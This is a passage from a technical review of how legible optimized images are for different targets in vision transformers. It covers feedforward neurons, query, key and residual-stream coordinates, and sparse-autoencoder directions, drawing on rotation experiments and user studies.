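Zhou and colleagues also varied width directly. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, widened the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, averaged each unit's output over the image and trained the new network to recognize scenes. Its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of AlexNet's, but it had many more concept detectors than the original. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units didn't add significantly more.

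A *detector* here is a unit that passes an automatic test on Broden, a set of images labelled for 1,197 visual concepts. The test finds the regions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5 percent, then divides the area they share with a concept's labelled regions by the total area that either covers. The unit detects the concept if this fraction exceeds 0.04, and the layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

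That score would rise with width even if each unit were no more likely to be interpretable, because there would be more units. Superposition predicts that a larger *proportion* of units should be interpretable, not just a larger number. The plateau beyond 768 units suggests that the network either had no more useful concepts to represent or could not separate them.

### Queries, keys and values have no natural coordinates

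The second explanation starts from the fact that different weights can compute exactly the same function. If we can scramble a set of coordinates and compensate elsewhere in the network, then the network's behaviour gives us no reason to prefer the original coordinates.

For one attention head, let $M$ be any invertible 64 by 64 matrix. Replace the query and key weights as follows:

$$W^h_Q \to W^h_Q M, \qquad W^h_K \to W^h_K (M^{-1})^\top$$

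Any query and key biases get the same factors. With queries and keys as row vectors, the new dot product is

$$(q_pM)\big(k_r(M^{-1})^\top\big)^\top = q_p M M^{-1} k_r^\top = q_p k_r^\top$$

so every attention score stays the same. For example, take a two-dimensional head with query (3, 1) and key (2, −1), whose dot product is 5. If

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the query becomes (3, 4) and the key becomes (3, −1), and the dot product is still 5. But maximizing the query's second coordinate is now a different task, because that coordinate is the sum of the two old ones. Two networks that agree on every photograph can therefore give different optimized images for "query coordinate 2".

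The same argument applies to values, with another invertible matrix $N$ and the head's output projection:

$$W^h_V \to W^h_V N, \qquad W^h_O \to N^{-1} W^h_O, \qquad \Big(\sum_r A^h_{pr}\, v^h_r N\Big) N^{-1} W^h_O = o^h_p W^h_O$$

For each head in ViT-B/16, $M$ and $N$ thus each contain 4,096 numbers that can be chosen freely. Coordinates from different heads cannot be mixed in this way, because each head has its own softmax. A head is therefore a well-defined component, although its 64 individual coordinates are not. Some newer models normalize queries and keys or rotate them according to position, which restricts the choice of $M$.

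### The residual stream and layer normalization

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) makes a similar argument for the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so we can transform the stream and adjust those matrices to compensate. They state this for any full-rank linear transformation, but layer normalization allows only some of these.

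Written out for one token $z$ with mean $\bar z$, layer normalization is

$$\text{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \bar z}{\text{std}(z)} + \beta$$

The next matrix can absorb layer normalization's scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$, so they don't make the coordinates special. Subtracting the mean removes the token's component along the all-ones vector, and the standard deviation then depends only on the length of what remains. A transformation that preserves lengths and leaves the all-ones vector in place therefore gives the same result whether it is applied before or after these two steps. Stretching the stream along one axis would not, because it would change the length.

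The other 767 dimensions can be rotated in any way. For ViT-B/16, this means rotating the patch embedding, the position embeddings, the class token and what each layer adds, then applying the reverse rotation to the inputs of each layer and the classifier. The class scores don't change, but coordinate 300 becomes a mixture of the old coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues checked this on a language model after replacing layer normalization with a version that treats all directions alike. They rotated the weights at random, and the loss of about 3.02 barely changed.

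### GELU fixes the neurons

The same trick fails for the feedforward layer. To rotate the neurons by a matrix $R$ without changing the function, $W_2$ would have to undo the rotation after GELU, which requires

$$R^{-1}\,\text{GELU}(Rt) = \text{GELU}(t)$$

for all inputs $t$. Two neurons are enough to show that this doesn't hold. If their inputs are (2, −2), GELU gives (1.95, −0.05), and the second neuron is nearly silent. Rotate the inputs by 45 degrees first and they become (2.83, 0). GELU then gives (2.82, 0), and rotating back gives (2.00, −2.00). The second neuron's output is now strongly negative.

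Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove a limit on which linear transformations can be undone after a nonlinearity. For almost any nonlinearity that acts on each number separately, an invertible linear transformation applied before it can be undone by another applied after it only if the first just reorders and rescales the coordinates. ReLU allows rescaling by positive factors, but GELU allows no rescaling. Since $\text{GELU}(t) = t\,\Phi(t)$, a factor $\lambda$ would have to satisfy $\Phi(\lambda t) = \Phi(t)$ for every $t$, which is true only for $\lambda = 1$. Neurons can therefore be reordered, but they can't be mixed without changing what the network computes.

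The layer therefore has a *privileged basis*, which favors meaningful neurons during training but doesn't prove that they are meaningful. In the fur example, GELU removes most of the interference from gravel and sky because the neuron lines up with fur. A neuron that mixed fur and gravel would pass both on. Lining up a query coordinate with fur wouldn't help the network, because it could get the same attention scores using any other basis.

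### Experiments with rotated activations

The best evidence comes from rotating a layer's activations, which changes the coordinates but not the width or the information. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and repeated the detector test. The number of detected concepts fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Since the width stayed the same, it can't explain the drop in interpretability.

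Some detected concepts survived the rotation, so an arbitrary direction can match a concept by chance. This could be why a few stream coordinates give good pictures. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the images that activate a unit most can be misleading. One rotated unit's top patches made it look like a consistent head detector, but it scored worse than the original unit over the whole dataset.

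The layer was about as useful after the rotation. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's later layers on both versions and reached 51.9 percent accuracy without the rotation and 51.7 percent with it. Brown, Vyas and Bansal got the opposite result in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023). They rotated the layers of a small convolutional network, froze them and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell sharply, about as much as if they had never trained the frozen layers.

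The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues rotated activations after the nonlinearity, where the next layer's weights can undo the rotation, while Brown and colleagues rotated them before the nonlinearity, which no later layer can undo.

Godfrey and colleagues came closest to testing whether the privileged basis is a cause. ResNet-50 applies a ReLU after each addition to the residual stream. They trained a version without that ReLU, which still reached 76.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and ran the detector test on both networks while rotating the residual outputs. They also tested ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that has no nonlinearity there either.

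| Network | Nonlinearity on the residual output | Share of interpretable units under rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | Stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | Rises |

The two networks without the nonlinearity had far fewer interpretable units, and their own coordinates were no more interpretable than random ones. A ViT's residual stream resembles these two networks (the last two rows), and its feedforward neurons resemble the network with the nonlinearity (the first row).

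The rise in the share of interpretable units in ConvNeXt after a random rotation is surprising. The lack of a privileged basis at that point explains why rotation does no harm, but not why it would help. One possibility is that a few directions have much larger values than the rest. A random rotation spreads a strong direction over every coordinate, so many units could start to detect the same concept, which would raise the share.

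Godfrey and colleagues found that the share of interpretable units also tended to rise with rotation inside the residual blocks of both ResNets. Most convolutions there feed into a ReLU, so the share should fall if the privileged-basis explanation is right. But the last convolution in each block doesn't feed directly into one, and they don't specify which convolution they measured. If they measured one that does, the result is evidence against the explanation.

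These rotation experiments used convolutional networks, but Godfrey and colleagues have some indirect evidence from vision transformers. They joined the first part of one trained network to the second part of another, using a small matrix to translate between them. In a simple convolutional network with ReLU, restricting the matrix to reorderings and positive rescalings lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. In small vision transformers, joined between blocks, the same restriction lowered accuracy much more than allowing any linear map did. This is what we'd expect if separately trained streams hold similar information in unrelated coordinates.

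*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) intervenes more directly, using new activation functions that single out directions other than the usual coordinate axes. It finds that activations cluster only around the new directions. The choice of nonlinearity therefore determines which directions are special, although those directions aren't necessarily interpretable to a person.

### Coordinates that training makes special

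The derivation for the residual stream concerns only what the network computes, so training can still favour particular coordinates. Elhage and colleagues found this in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of its tokens' 1,280 coordinates had extreme values.

They measured the effect with *kurtosis*, a statistic that rises when a few values are much larger than the rest. If features point in random directions, a token's coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

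To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues trained models that rotate the stream whenever a layer reads from it or writes to it. These models learned just as well, and their streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But when every layer used the same rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates where the layers compute. They ruled out layer normalization, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and provisionally blamed the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update separately and so treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this with a 12-million-parameter language model, which had no privileged basis in its stream when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

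Vision transformers are usually trained with Adam or a variant of it, so their residual stream coordinates probably aren't completely arbitrary. This weakens the privileged-basis explanation less than it might seem, because a high kurtosis can come from very few coordinates. If 767 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and one has a value of 20, the kurtosis is already about 90, even though the other 767 are no more meaningful than before. ConvNeXt is also usually trained with a variant of Adam, and its residual coordinates were less interpretable than random directions.

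### What a privileged basis leaves unexplained

A neuron with a fixed identity can still respond to several things. The CLIP neuron that Ghiasi and colleagues associate with morbidity, for example, responds to skulls, zombies and bloody weapons, although these may count as one concept. The feedforward layer may have more features to represent than its 3,072 neurons, in which case some neurons must represent more than one. This sharing, called superposition, is still needed to explain why some feedforward neurons give mixed or partial images.

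There is also no single correct set of neurons for a task. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and matched their neurons as closely as possible. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. Copying and freezing just the first two blocks made later neurons much more alike, including in vision transformers. A legible image therefore describes a neuron in one trained model, and a second training run may divide the same information among neurons differently.

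Training choices also matter. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 percent, but the number of detectors fell significantly, even though the layer kept the same width and nonlinearity. They guess that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training.

Attention scores are a more serious problem for the explanation. The matrix $M$ changes queries and keys but not scores, so each score has a fixed identity, as a neuron does. Yet Ottlik's images for scores were hard to interpret.

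Feedforward neurons probably give more legible images because a neuron's direction stays fixed during the search, while an attention score's query and key both change. Class scores have the advantages of a fixed identity and a fixed direction, and they can give recognizable images.

This evidence suggests that neurons give more legible images than query, key and stream coordinates mainly because they have a privileged basis. Rotation reduces interpretability at a fixed width, and removing a nonlinearity takes away the advantage of a network's own coordinates. Width probably affects how many features have their own neuron. However, most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks and detector tests, so it supports the explanation for optimized ViT images only by analogy.

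### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most direct test needs no training. Take the 3,072 post-GELU values in a middle block of ViT-B/16, multiply them by a random rotation, and maximize single coordinates of the result. $W_2$ could undo the rotation, so the rotated layer holds the same information in the same number of coordinates. The second test is to train ViT-B/16 with only 768 neurons in each feedforward layer. The two explanations disagree about both:

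| Target | Numbers per token | Privileged basis | Prediction if width decides | Prediction if the basis decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neurons | 3,072 | Yes | Legible | Legible |
| Rotated neurons | 3,072 | No | Legible | Mostly illegible |
| Neurons in a narrow layer | 768 | Yes | Mostly illegible | Legible |
| Stream coordinates | 768 | No | Mostly illegible | Mostly illegible |

The rotation test needs a few controls. A rotated coordinate can be strongly negative, whereas a neuron after GELU can't, and this difference alone could affect the search. Repeating the comparison before GELU removes it. The smoothing penalty should also be equally strong relative to each target, which can be done by dividing every target by its standard deviation over a set of photographs. Whoever judges the images shouldn't know which ones come from rotated coordinates.

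Fifty neurons and fifty rotated coordinates, all chosen at random, would be enough to detect a large effect. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates would be at most about 10 percentage points, so a gap like the one in AlexNet should be obvious. At 90 seconds per image, all 100 images would take about two and a half hours on the graphics card that Ghiasi and colleagues used.

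The narrow model is harder to interpret because cutting the feedforward layer to a quarter of its width also makes the network less capable. Adding blocks could make up for some of the lost accuracy. It would help to train models of several widths and compare the proportion of legible neurons in each rather than the total number.

A third model could test whether the nonlinearity is the cause. Applying GELU to every query and key coordinate before computing the attention scores would give the query and key vectors a privileged basis without making them wider. If the images for their coordinates became legible, width couldn't be the reason.

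## Learned directions as targets

The rotation experiments suggest that single coordinates of the residual stream make poor targets because training does little to align the network's features with them. But the target can be any direction $d$ in the 768-dimensional space of a patch token, with $d \cdot z_p$ replacing $z_{p,i}$ in the objective. A coordinate is the special case where $d$ has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere.

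Researchers find useful directions by collecting the tokens a network computes for many photographs and looking for patterns. A direction found this way doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes. If we rotate the residual stream by a matrix $R$ without changing the network's function, the direction $d$ rotates with each token $z$. Their dot product stays the same, $(zR)\cdot(dR) = z\cdot d$, and so does the optimized image.

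### Two features in one coordinate

Suppose a token's vector has only two coordinates, and the network represents fur as $f = (0.6, 0.8)$ and gravel as $g = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Maximizing coordinate 2 gives a mixture of fur and gravel, as in the earlier example with fur, gravel and sky.

If patches rarely contain both fur and gravel, their tokens fall along two lines, and an algorithm designed to find simple descriptions of the data can find those lines. Each line gives us two possible targets. For fur, we can use either $f$ itself, the direction in which the network writes fur, or $e = (0.8, 0.6)$, which is at right angles to gravel and so reads fur without interference from gravel.

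| Patch contains | Token $z$ | Coordinate 2 | $z \cdot f$ | Cosine of $z$ and $f$ | $z \cdot e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Gravel | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Fur and gravel | (0, 1.6) | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Fur, twice as strong | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.6 | 2 | 1 | 1.92 |

The dot product with $f$ rises more with fur than with gravel, but adding gravel still raises it by 0.28 because the two directions overlap. The dot product with $e$ doesn't change when gravel is added. The cosine falls when gravel appears, but it doesn't rise when the fur gets stronger.

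With superposition, $e$ has no exact counterpart for most features, because no direction can be orthogonal to all the others. If the remaining interference is small, a threshold can remove it.

### Training a sparse autoencoder on patch tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions at once, with a reading direction and a writing direction for each feature. Kim and colleagues used a common type, the TopK SAE, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*:

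$$a = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b)\big), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row $w_i$ per feature, which corresponds to $e$ in the example. TopK keeps the $k$ largest results and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the token from the matching columns $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which correspond to $f$. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset $b$ to reduce the squared error $\lvert z - \hat z\rvert^2$. Because only $k$ features are available per token, the error is lowest when the directions match patterns that recur across many patches.

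Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of three models: a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model with registers. They used every token from the ImageNet training images, including class and register tokens. An extra loss term revived features that never activated. Training took 12 to 14 hours per model on an RTX 3090.

An SAE qualified for use if its squared error was below 15 percent of the token's squared length. At that limit, the error vector is 39 percent as long as the token. Deeper layers generally needed more features, or more active features per token, to meet this threshold, although the last two layers needed fewer.

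### Dot product, cosine similarity and SAE activation

A direction still leaves several possible objectives. They differ in the gradient they pass back to each token:

| Objective, summed over patches | Value at one token | Gradient at that token |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | $d \cdot z$ | $d$ |
| Cosine similarity | $\cos\theta = \hat d \cdot \hat z$ | $(\hat d - \cos\theta\,\hat z)/\lvert z\rvert$ |
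| SAE feature before TopK | $w_i \cdot (z - b)$ | $w_i$ |
| SAE feature after TopK | $w_i \cdot (z - b)$ if among the $k$ largest, otherwise 0 | $w_i$ or 0 |

Hats on $d$ and $z$ mark vectors rescaled to length 1. The dot product rewards a longer token even if its content stays the same. Cosine similarity removes that reward but also penalizes everything else in the patch. If a token is the sum of 32 equally strong features at right angles to one another, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{32}$, about 0.18. To push one cosine towards 1, the search has to remove the other 31 features, including some that a patch needs to look natural.

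Extreme coordinates make this worse because they can account for much of the length of a token's vector. A search that maximizes cosine similarity may then use its steps to shrink those coordinates instead of strengthening the feature. Multiplying the dot product by the cosine is a possible compromise. In the table of fur and gravel, with $f$ as the direction, this product is 2 for strong fur and about 1.02 for the mixture.

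The choice between dot product and cosine matters less after normalization. Kim and colleagues shift and rescale each token to mean zero and variance one before it enters the SAE. Every token then has the same length, so the dot product is a constant multiple of the cosine. Anyone who uses their $w_i$ as a target has to apply the same normalization first, or the objective will measure something different from the feature they studied.

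The activation after TopK is the value the SAE uses for its reconstruction, but it can give the search no gradient. Suppose an SAE has 6,144 features and keeps 32 per token. If every feature were equally likely to be kept on a noise image, a given feature would be active at about one of the 196 patches on average, and there would be a 36 percent chance that it was active at none, in which case the gradient would be exactly zero.

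A simple remedy is to start with the value before TopK and switch to the value after it once the feature is active, much like starting a silent neuron on its pre-GELU value. Random alterations to the image also help, because the feature may be among the top k on some of the altered copies. Using the value before TopK for the whole run pushes the pattern to spread, as a pre-GELU sum does.

### Directions in attention activations

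Learned directions can also replace the arbitrary coordinates inside an attention head, but the features found may depend on which tensor the SAE is trained on. A head's queries can be multiplied by any invertible matrix $M$ without affecting its attention scores, as long as its keys are transformed to compensate. An SAE's squared error stays the same only if $M$ is a rotation or reflection. If $M$ stretches some directions, errors in those directions count more in the SAE's loss, so SAEs trained on two equivalent networks may learn different features.

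The head's contribution to the stream, $o^h_p W^h_O$, avoids this problem because it stays the same when we change the head's internal coordinates. An SAE trained on it therefore describes what the head passes on. The target would be $\sum_p w_i \cdot (o^h_pW^h_O - b)$, which still mixes the effects of values and attention, as any head output does.

### Ratings of SAE features

Kim and colleagues tested whether people find SAE features more interpretable than raw "neurons". For each layer, they sampled 640 displays at random from both groups. They rated each display as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing which group it came from. Sixteen students with no specialist knowledge of the field also rated displays by this procedure, spending about two hours each.

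Both sets of raters scored features significantly higher than neurons at every layer. Kim and colleagues plot the average scores but don't give the numbers in the text. Features in early and late layers were generally easier to interpret than those in the middle layers.

The paper doesn't define "neuron", but it says the SAE splits neurons into features, and the SAE's input is the residual stream. The neurons are therefore almost certainly coordinates of the residual stream, not feedforward neurons. The ratings support targeting learned directions over stream coordinates, but they don't show how either compares with feedforward neurons, the usual target for activation maximization.

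The displays showed the photographs and individual patches that activate a feature most, along with class information. Kim and colleagues considered optimized images but rejected them because earlier work had found them less effective than photographs and less interpretable in ViTs. The ratings show that people can recognize what many of these directions respond to in photographs, but this doesn't guarantee that gradient ascent can produce it.

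The roughly 6,600 hand-labelled features include 200 from each layer, which implies eleven layers per model, although each model has twelve blocks. Some of these features would be difficult to visualize with a standard recipe. One in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners only when they line up with the patch grid, so heavy jitter would probably erase its pattern. Some middle-layer features respond to vanishing points or to the narrow space between two objects, which a repeated texture can't easily show.

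In another test, which didn't depend on human judgement, Kim and colleagues looked for small sets of units that could reproduce a model's score for the correct class, and measured the share of the score that each set preserved. Averaged over a range of set sizes, features preserved 94.1 percent of the score in the supervised ViT, while stream coordinates preserved 61.4 percent. The gap was larger in DINOv2 and CLIP. However, the feature sets could include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra unit, so the result can't be credited to the learned directions alone.

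### Optimized images from convolutional networks

Fel and colleagues used MACO to visualize directions from CRAFT, a method that finds concepts by factoring a network's activations into non-negative parts. They covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet50 and showed each image beside the photograph patches that most activate its concept. They say they optimized each image to match the concept's activation pattern but give no formula, so the objective could be a dot product or a similarity measure.

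CRAFT's factorization needs non-negative activations, so it suits a ResNet layer that ends in a ReLU but can't be applied directly to a ViT's residual stream, where values can be negative. An SAE can take negative activations as input.

Görgün and colleagues also visualized CRAFT directions in a ResNet50, but they used each direction to select activations instead of maximizing it. For each reference photograph, they found the location in the penultimate layer where the activations had the highest cosine similarity with the direction, and traced backwards from there to find which earlier activations contributed. They then applied VITAL's usual distribution matching to those earlier activations, weighted by their contribution.

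*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows activation maximization of an SAE feature in a ResNet-18. The image starts as noise, develops round shapes and ends with the texture of golf balls. The network classified only ten kinds of object, and each class had one dominant SAE feature, so the "golf ball" feature is close to a class score. A recognizable image is therefore less surprising than it would be for a feature in a middle layer. Flovik also trained an SAE on the final class token of ViT-B/16, but illustrated those features with heatmaps on photographs.

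### Universal sparse autoencoders

The most relevant images for vision transformers come from Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one set of 6,144 features to describe the final-layer activations of three models: DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP, which learns from images and captions. Each model $m$ has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the feature numbers. At each training step, the procedure encodes one model's activations $A^{(m)}$ and reconstructs those of every model from the result:

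$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \text{TopK}\big(W^{(m)}_{\text{enc}}(A^{(m)} - b^{(m)})\big)\,D^{(j)} \big\rVert$$

A feature reduces this loss most if it carries information that all three models represent. Thasarathan and colleagues then choose a feature number and optimize a separate image for each model, which they call *coordinated activation maximization*. Each image comes from ordinary activation maximization on one network, and only the feature number links the three. Other methods optimize a single image against several models at once.

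Their objective, as written, is the feature's activation after TopK, which they optimize with MACO. It isn't clear from the formula how to combine patches. They show images for features they label as curves, crosses, brown grass, round objects, keypads and objects seen from above. Simpler patterns often appeared at a much larger scale in DINOv2's images than in the other models' images.

These pictures are the best available sign that learned directions can make the deep residual stream usable as a target. Ghiasi and colleagues got tangled images from single coordinates in deep layers, while Thasarathan and colleagues got recognizable patterns from learned directions in the last layer. But Thasarathan's group also used a stronger image prior and chose which features to display. Running MACO on single coordinates and random directions from the same layer would isolate the effect of the learned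 directions.

Optimized images can add to what photographs show about a feature. For example, the brown grass feature is active on grass in photographs, but some of its optimized images also contain birds. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that animals also influence its activation.

Attention allows a feature's activation at one patch to depend on other patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced the activations of SAE features in CLIP back to the image patches that caused them. Those patches often differed from the ones where the feature was active. For example, one feature seemed to detect an open mouth, judging by its most active patches, but it also needed eyes and a nose. Inserting the traced patches restored activations more effectively than inserting the most active ones.

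So an optimized image may reveal context that a display of top patches leaves out. The birds could also be a side effect of an SAE that mixes grass with something else. Removing birds from photographs of grass and measuring the change in activation would show whether birds affect it, but not whether the mixing happens in the network or in the SAE.

### What else the image depends on

An SAE feature depends on how the SAE was trained as well as on the network, unlike a feedforward neuron, which is part of the network itself. The training photographs limit which directions the SAE can find, and its size affects how specific its features are. A small SAE might have one feature for fur, while a larger one has separate features for dog fur and cat fur. Activation maximization would produce a different image for each of these features.

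The training objective matters as well. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their shared features with those of SAEs trained on each model alone, counting two features as a match if their writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. They found matches for 38 percent of the features with the supervised ViT, 26 percent with DINOv2 and 23 percent with SigLIP. Random directions gave no matches, so chance doesn't explain the overlap, but most of the shared features had no close counterpart in the single-model SAEs.

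*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) treats SAE features only as candidates, because the features can change between training runs, split a concept or mix several. The study tracks features of the class token across layers and training checkpoints, but doesn't optimize images. It also points out a difficulty with reusing a direction in another layer. If an SAE feature no longer responds to the same photographs there, the information may have disappeared or may lie along a different direction.

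Kim and colleagues found a case where a feature's direction changes between neighbouring layers. Two features in layer 3 had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in layer 4, while their sum had a similarity of 0.62, so the later feature seems to combine them. A learned direction is therefore safest as a target after the block where it was learned.

Reconstruction error is harder to see in the finished image. SAEs that Thasarathan and colleagues trained on single models explained about 80 percent of the variance in DINOv2's activations and 70 percent in those of SigLIP and the supervised ViT. The SAEs have no features to maximize for whatever is in the unexplained variance. Those figures are also for photographs, while activation maximization starts from noise and can produce images far from the SAE's training data. It could find an image that strongly activates $w_i$ but whose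 tokens the SAE reconstructs badly.

Comparing the SAE's reconstruction error on the optimized image with its error on photographs that activate the same feature takes little compute. If the error is much higher on the optimized image, the image may be exploiting the encoder. Training a second SAE from different starting weights takes more compute, but it directly tests whether the feature is stable. If the closest matching direction in the second SAE gives a similar image, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one SAE.

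## How the legibility of different targets has been measured

Most researchers who visualize a ViT start from a ranking that places feedforward neurons well above queries, keys and values in legibility. Ghiasi and colleagues, who proposed it, support it with a set of images. They don't report selecting units at random, asking anyone to rate the images or computing a legibility score.

Nobody seems to have run such a comparison since. Kim and colleagues came closest with blind ratings of SAE features and stream coordinates, but the raters saw photographs, not optimized images. Other studies have measured legibility carefully, but they mostly compared methods or networks and kept the kind of target fixed.

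### Predicting what a class score prefers

Fel and colleagues tested whether optimized images help people predict a network's behaviour. On each trial, a participant saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square hiding a different part, and tried to pick the copy that the network "favoured", meaning gave the higher class score. Three groups of participants also saw four images optimized for that score. One of these groups saw images from the Fourier method, and the other two saw MACO images (with or without the transparency mask). A fourth group saw no optimized images. The targets were 19 ImageNet class scores, such as broccoli and Nile crocodile, in each of VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT.

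The group that sees no optimized images is essential because people can often guess the answer. In a pilot with 42 people, one square covered the part that mattered most to the class score, while the other often covered background. Participants in this group still chose correctly 83 percent of the time, presumably by picking the copy where the object was visible. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved the second square onto another object or a different part of the same one.

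They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, which left 174. The results are differences in log-odds, which the last column converts into a multiple of the odds of a correct answer:

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask, against no images | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with mask, against no images | 0.69 | 2.0 |
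| Fourier method, against no images | 0.26 (not significant) | 1.3 |
| ResNet50, against the ViT | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| VGG16, against the ViT | 0.35 | 1.4 |

Someone who would be right 60 percent of the time without help would be right 75 percent of the time with the masked MACO images. The Fourier figure follows from the other published differences and is small enough that the Fourier images may not have helped at all.

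The ViT was significantly harder than both convolutional networks, but this doesn't show that its optimized images were less legible. The comparison pools all four groups, including the one that saw no images. The squares also depended on the network, and the part of a photograph that matters most to a ViT may be harder to guess. Less legible images would help people less. Fel and colleagues fitted one statistical model that allowed the benefit of seeing the images to differ between networks and one that didn't, and the two did almost equally well (11,482 and 11,481 on a criterion where lower is better).

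One automatic test measured how often six other classifiers recognized the optimized images. On average, they recognized 64 percent of the ViT's MACO images and 40 percent of its Fourier images. For a ResNet, they recognized 91 and 38 percent respectively, so MACO's advantage was much larger.

### Matching photographs instead of maximizing

VITAL, the method by Görgün and colleagues that imitates the activations of reference photographs, compares them with those of the optimized image one channel at a time. Let $a_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge a_{(P)}$ be a channel's values at the $P$ positions of the optimized image, sorted by size, and let $\bar r_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th largest value averaged over the references. The search reduces

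$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\big(a_{(k)} - \bar r_{(k)}\big)^2$$

averaged over the channels of a layer and summed over a few layers.

Suppose a channel detects eyes at four positions in an image, and its sorted values for the reference photographs are 5, 5, 0 and 0. An image with eyes at every position has values of 5, 5, 5 and 5. These sum to 20, twice the total for the references, so ordinary activation maximization scores it higher. Under VITAL, that image has a loss of 12.5, while an image with two eyes has a loss of zero. Sorting discards position, so the two eyes can be anywhere. This may be why VITAL's images still have errors in spatial arrangement, which Görgün and colleagues illustrate with a distorted Persian cat.

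For a class score, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class, and the class score doesn't appear in the loss. For an inner neuron, the references are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. In this case, VITAL also weights the activations by an estimate of how much each one contributed to the neuron. Grass that often surrounds a bird should therefore have little influence on the image for a neuron that detects beaks.

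To measure recognizability, Görgün and colleagues had a CLIP model choose among the 1,000 ImageNet class names for each image. These are the percentages it got right for two large ViTs:

| Images | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 64.78 | 65.83 |
| VITAL | 68.17 | 55.97 |
| MACO | 3.93 | 17.53 |
| Fourier method | 1.67 | 10.30 |

For ViT-L/16, CLIP recognized VITAL's images more often than real photographs, even though the classifier had labelled those photographs correctly. CLIP's recognition rate evidently depends on how typical an image's features are of its class, which is different from how accurately the image shows what the ViT computes.

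Some of that recognizability also comes from the reference photographs. In a test on ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues contaminated the references with photographs from other classes. With 20 such photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.62 to 47.30 percent, while ResNet50 still recognized 99.93 percent of the images. The network and the class were the same throughout, so the loss of legibility came from the references.

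MACO's low scores also need some caution because they come from researchers testing a competing method. ResNet50 recognized only 29.43 percent of the MACO images that Görgün and colleagues made for its own class scores. In Fel and colleagues' tests, classifiers not used in the optimization recognized between 82 and 97 percent of the MACO images made for a ResNetV2. The two groups used different networks, image sizes and optimizers, and any of these could contribute to the gap.

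### Which networks the VITAL user studies covered

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well class images matched a word, rate how well images for inner neurons matched the photograph crops that activate those neurons most, and describe class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks.

The inner-neuron task is the most relevant one for choosing a target, but it almost certainly covered only ResNet50. Görgün and colleagues don't name the network used in the task, but they give inner-neuron settings for ResNet50 alone, and all their other inner-neuron results come from it. The task's design also favours VITAL, because VITAL builds its image from the activations of the top crops and participants judged how closely the image resembled such crops.

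In a second study, 42 people predicted activations in a task much like the one Fel and colleagues had used. For nine inner neurons of ResNet50, participants were right 95.24 percent of the time with VITAL, 88.89 percent with MACO and 87.30 percent with the Fourier method. If each person saw each neuron with one method, those rates correspond to 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126. Görgün and colleagues do not report a control group that saw no images, so some of the correct answers may have come from luck or common sense.

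They also compared how strongly the images for 90 ResNet50 neurons activated their targets with the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most. An optimized image activated its neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen one of these photographs about 56 percent of the time with VITAL, 31 percent with the Fourier method and 26 percent with MACO. The Fourier method and MACO, the two that try to maximize activation, thus usually produced images that activated the neuron less than these photographs did. A legibility study should report the activation that each image reached, because an image with such low activation is weak evidence about the target.

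### Separating the prior from the target

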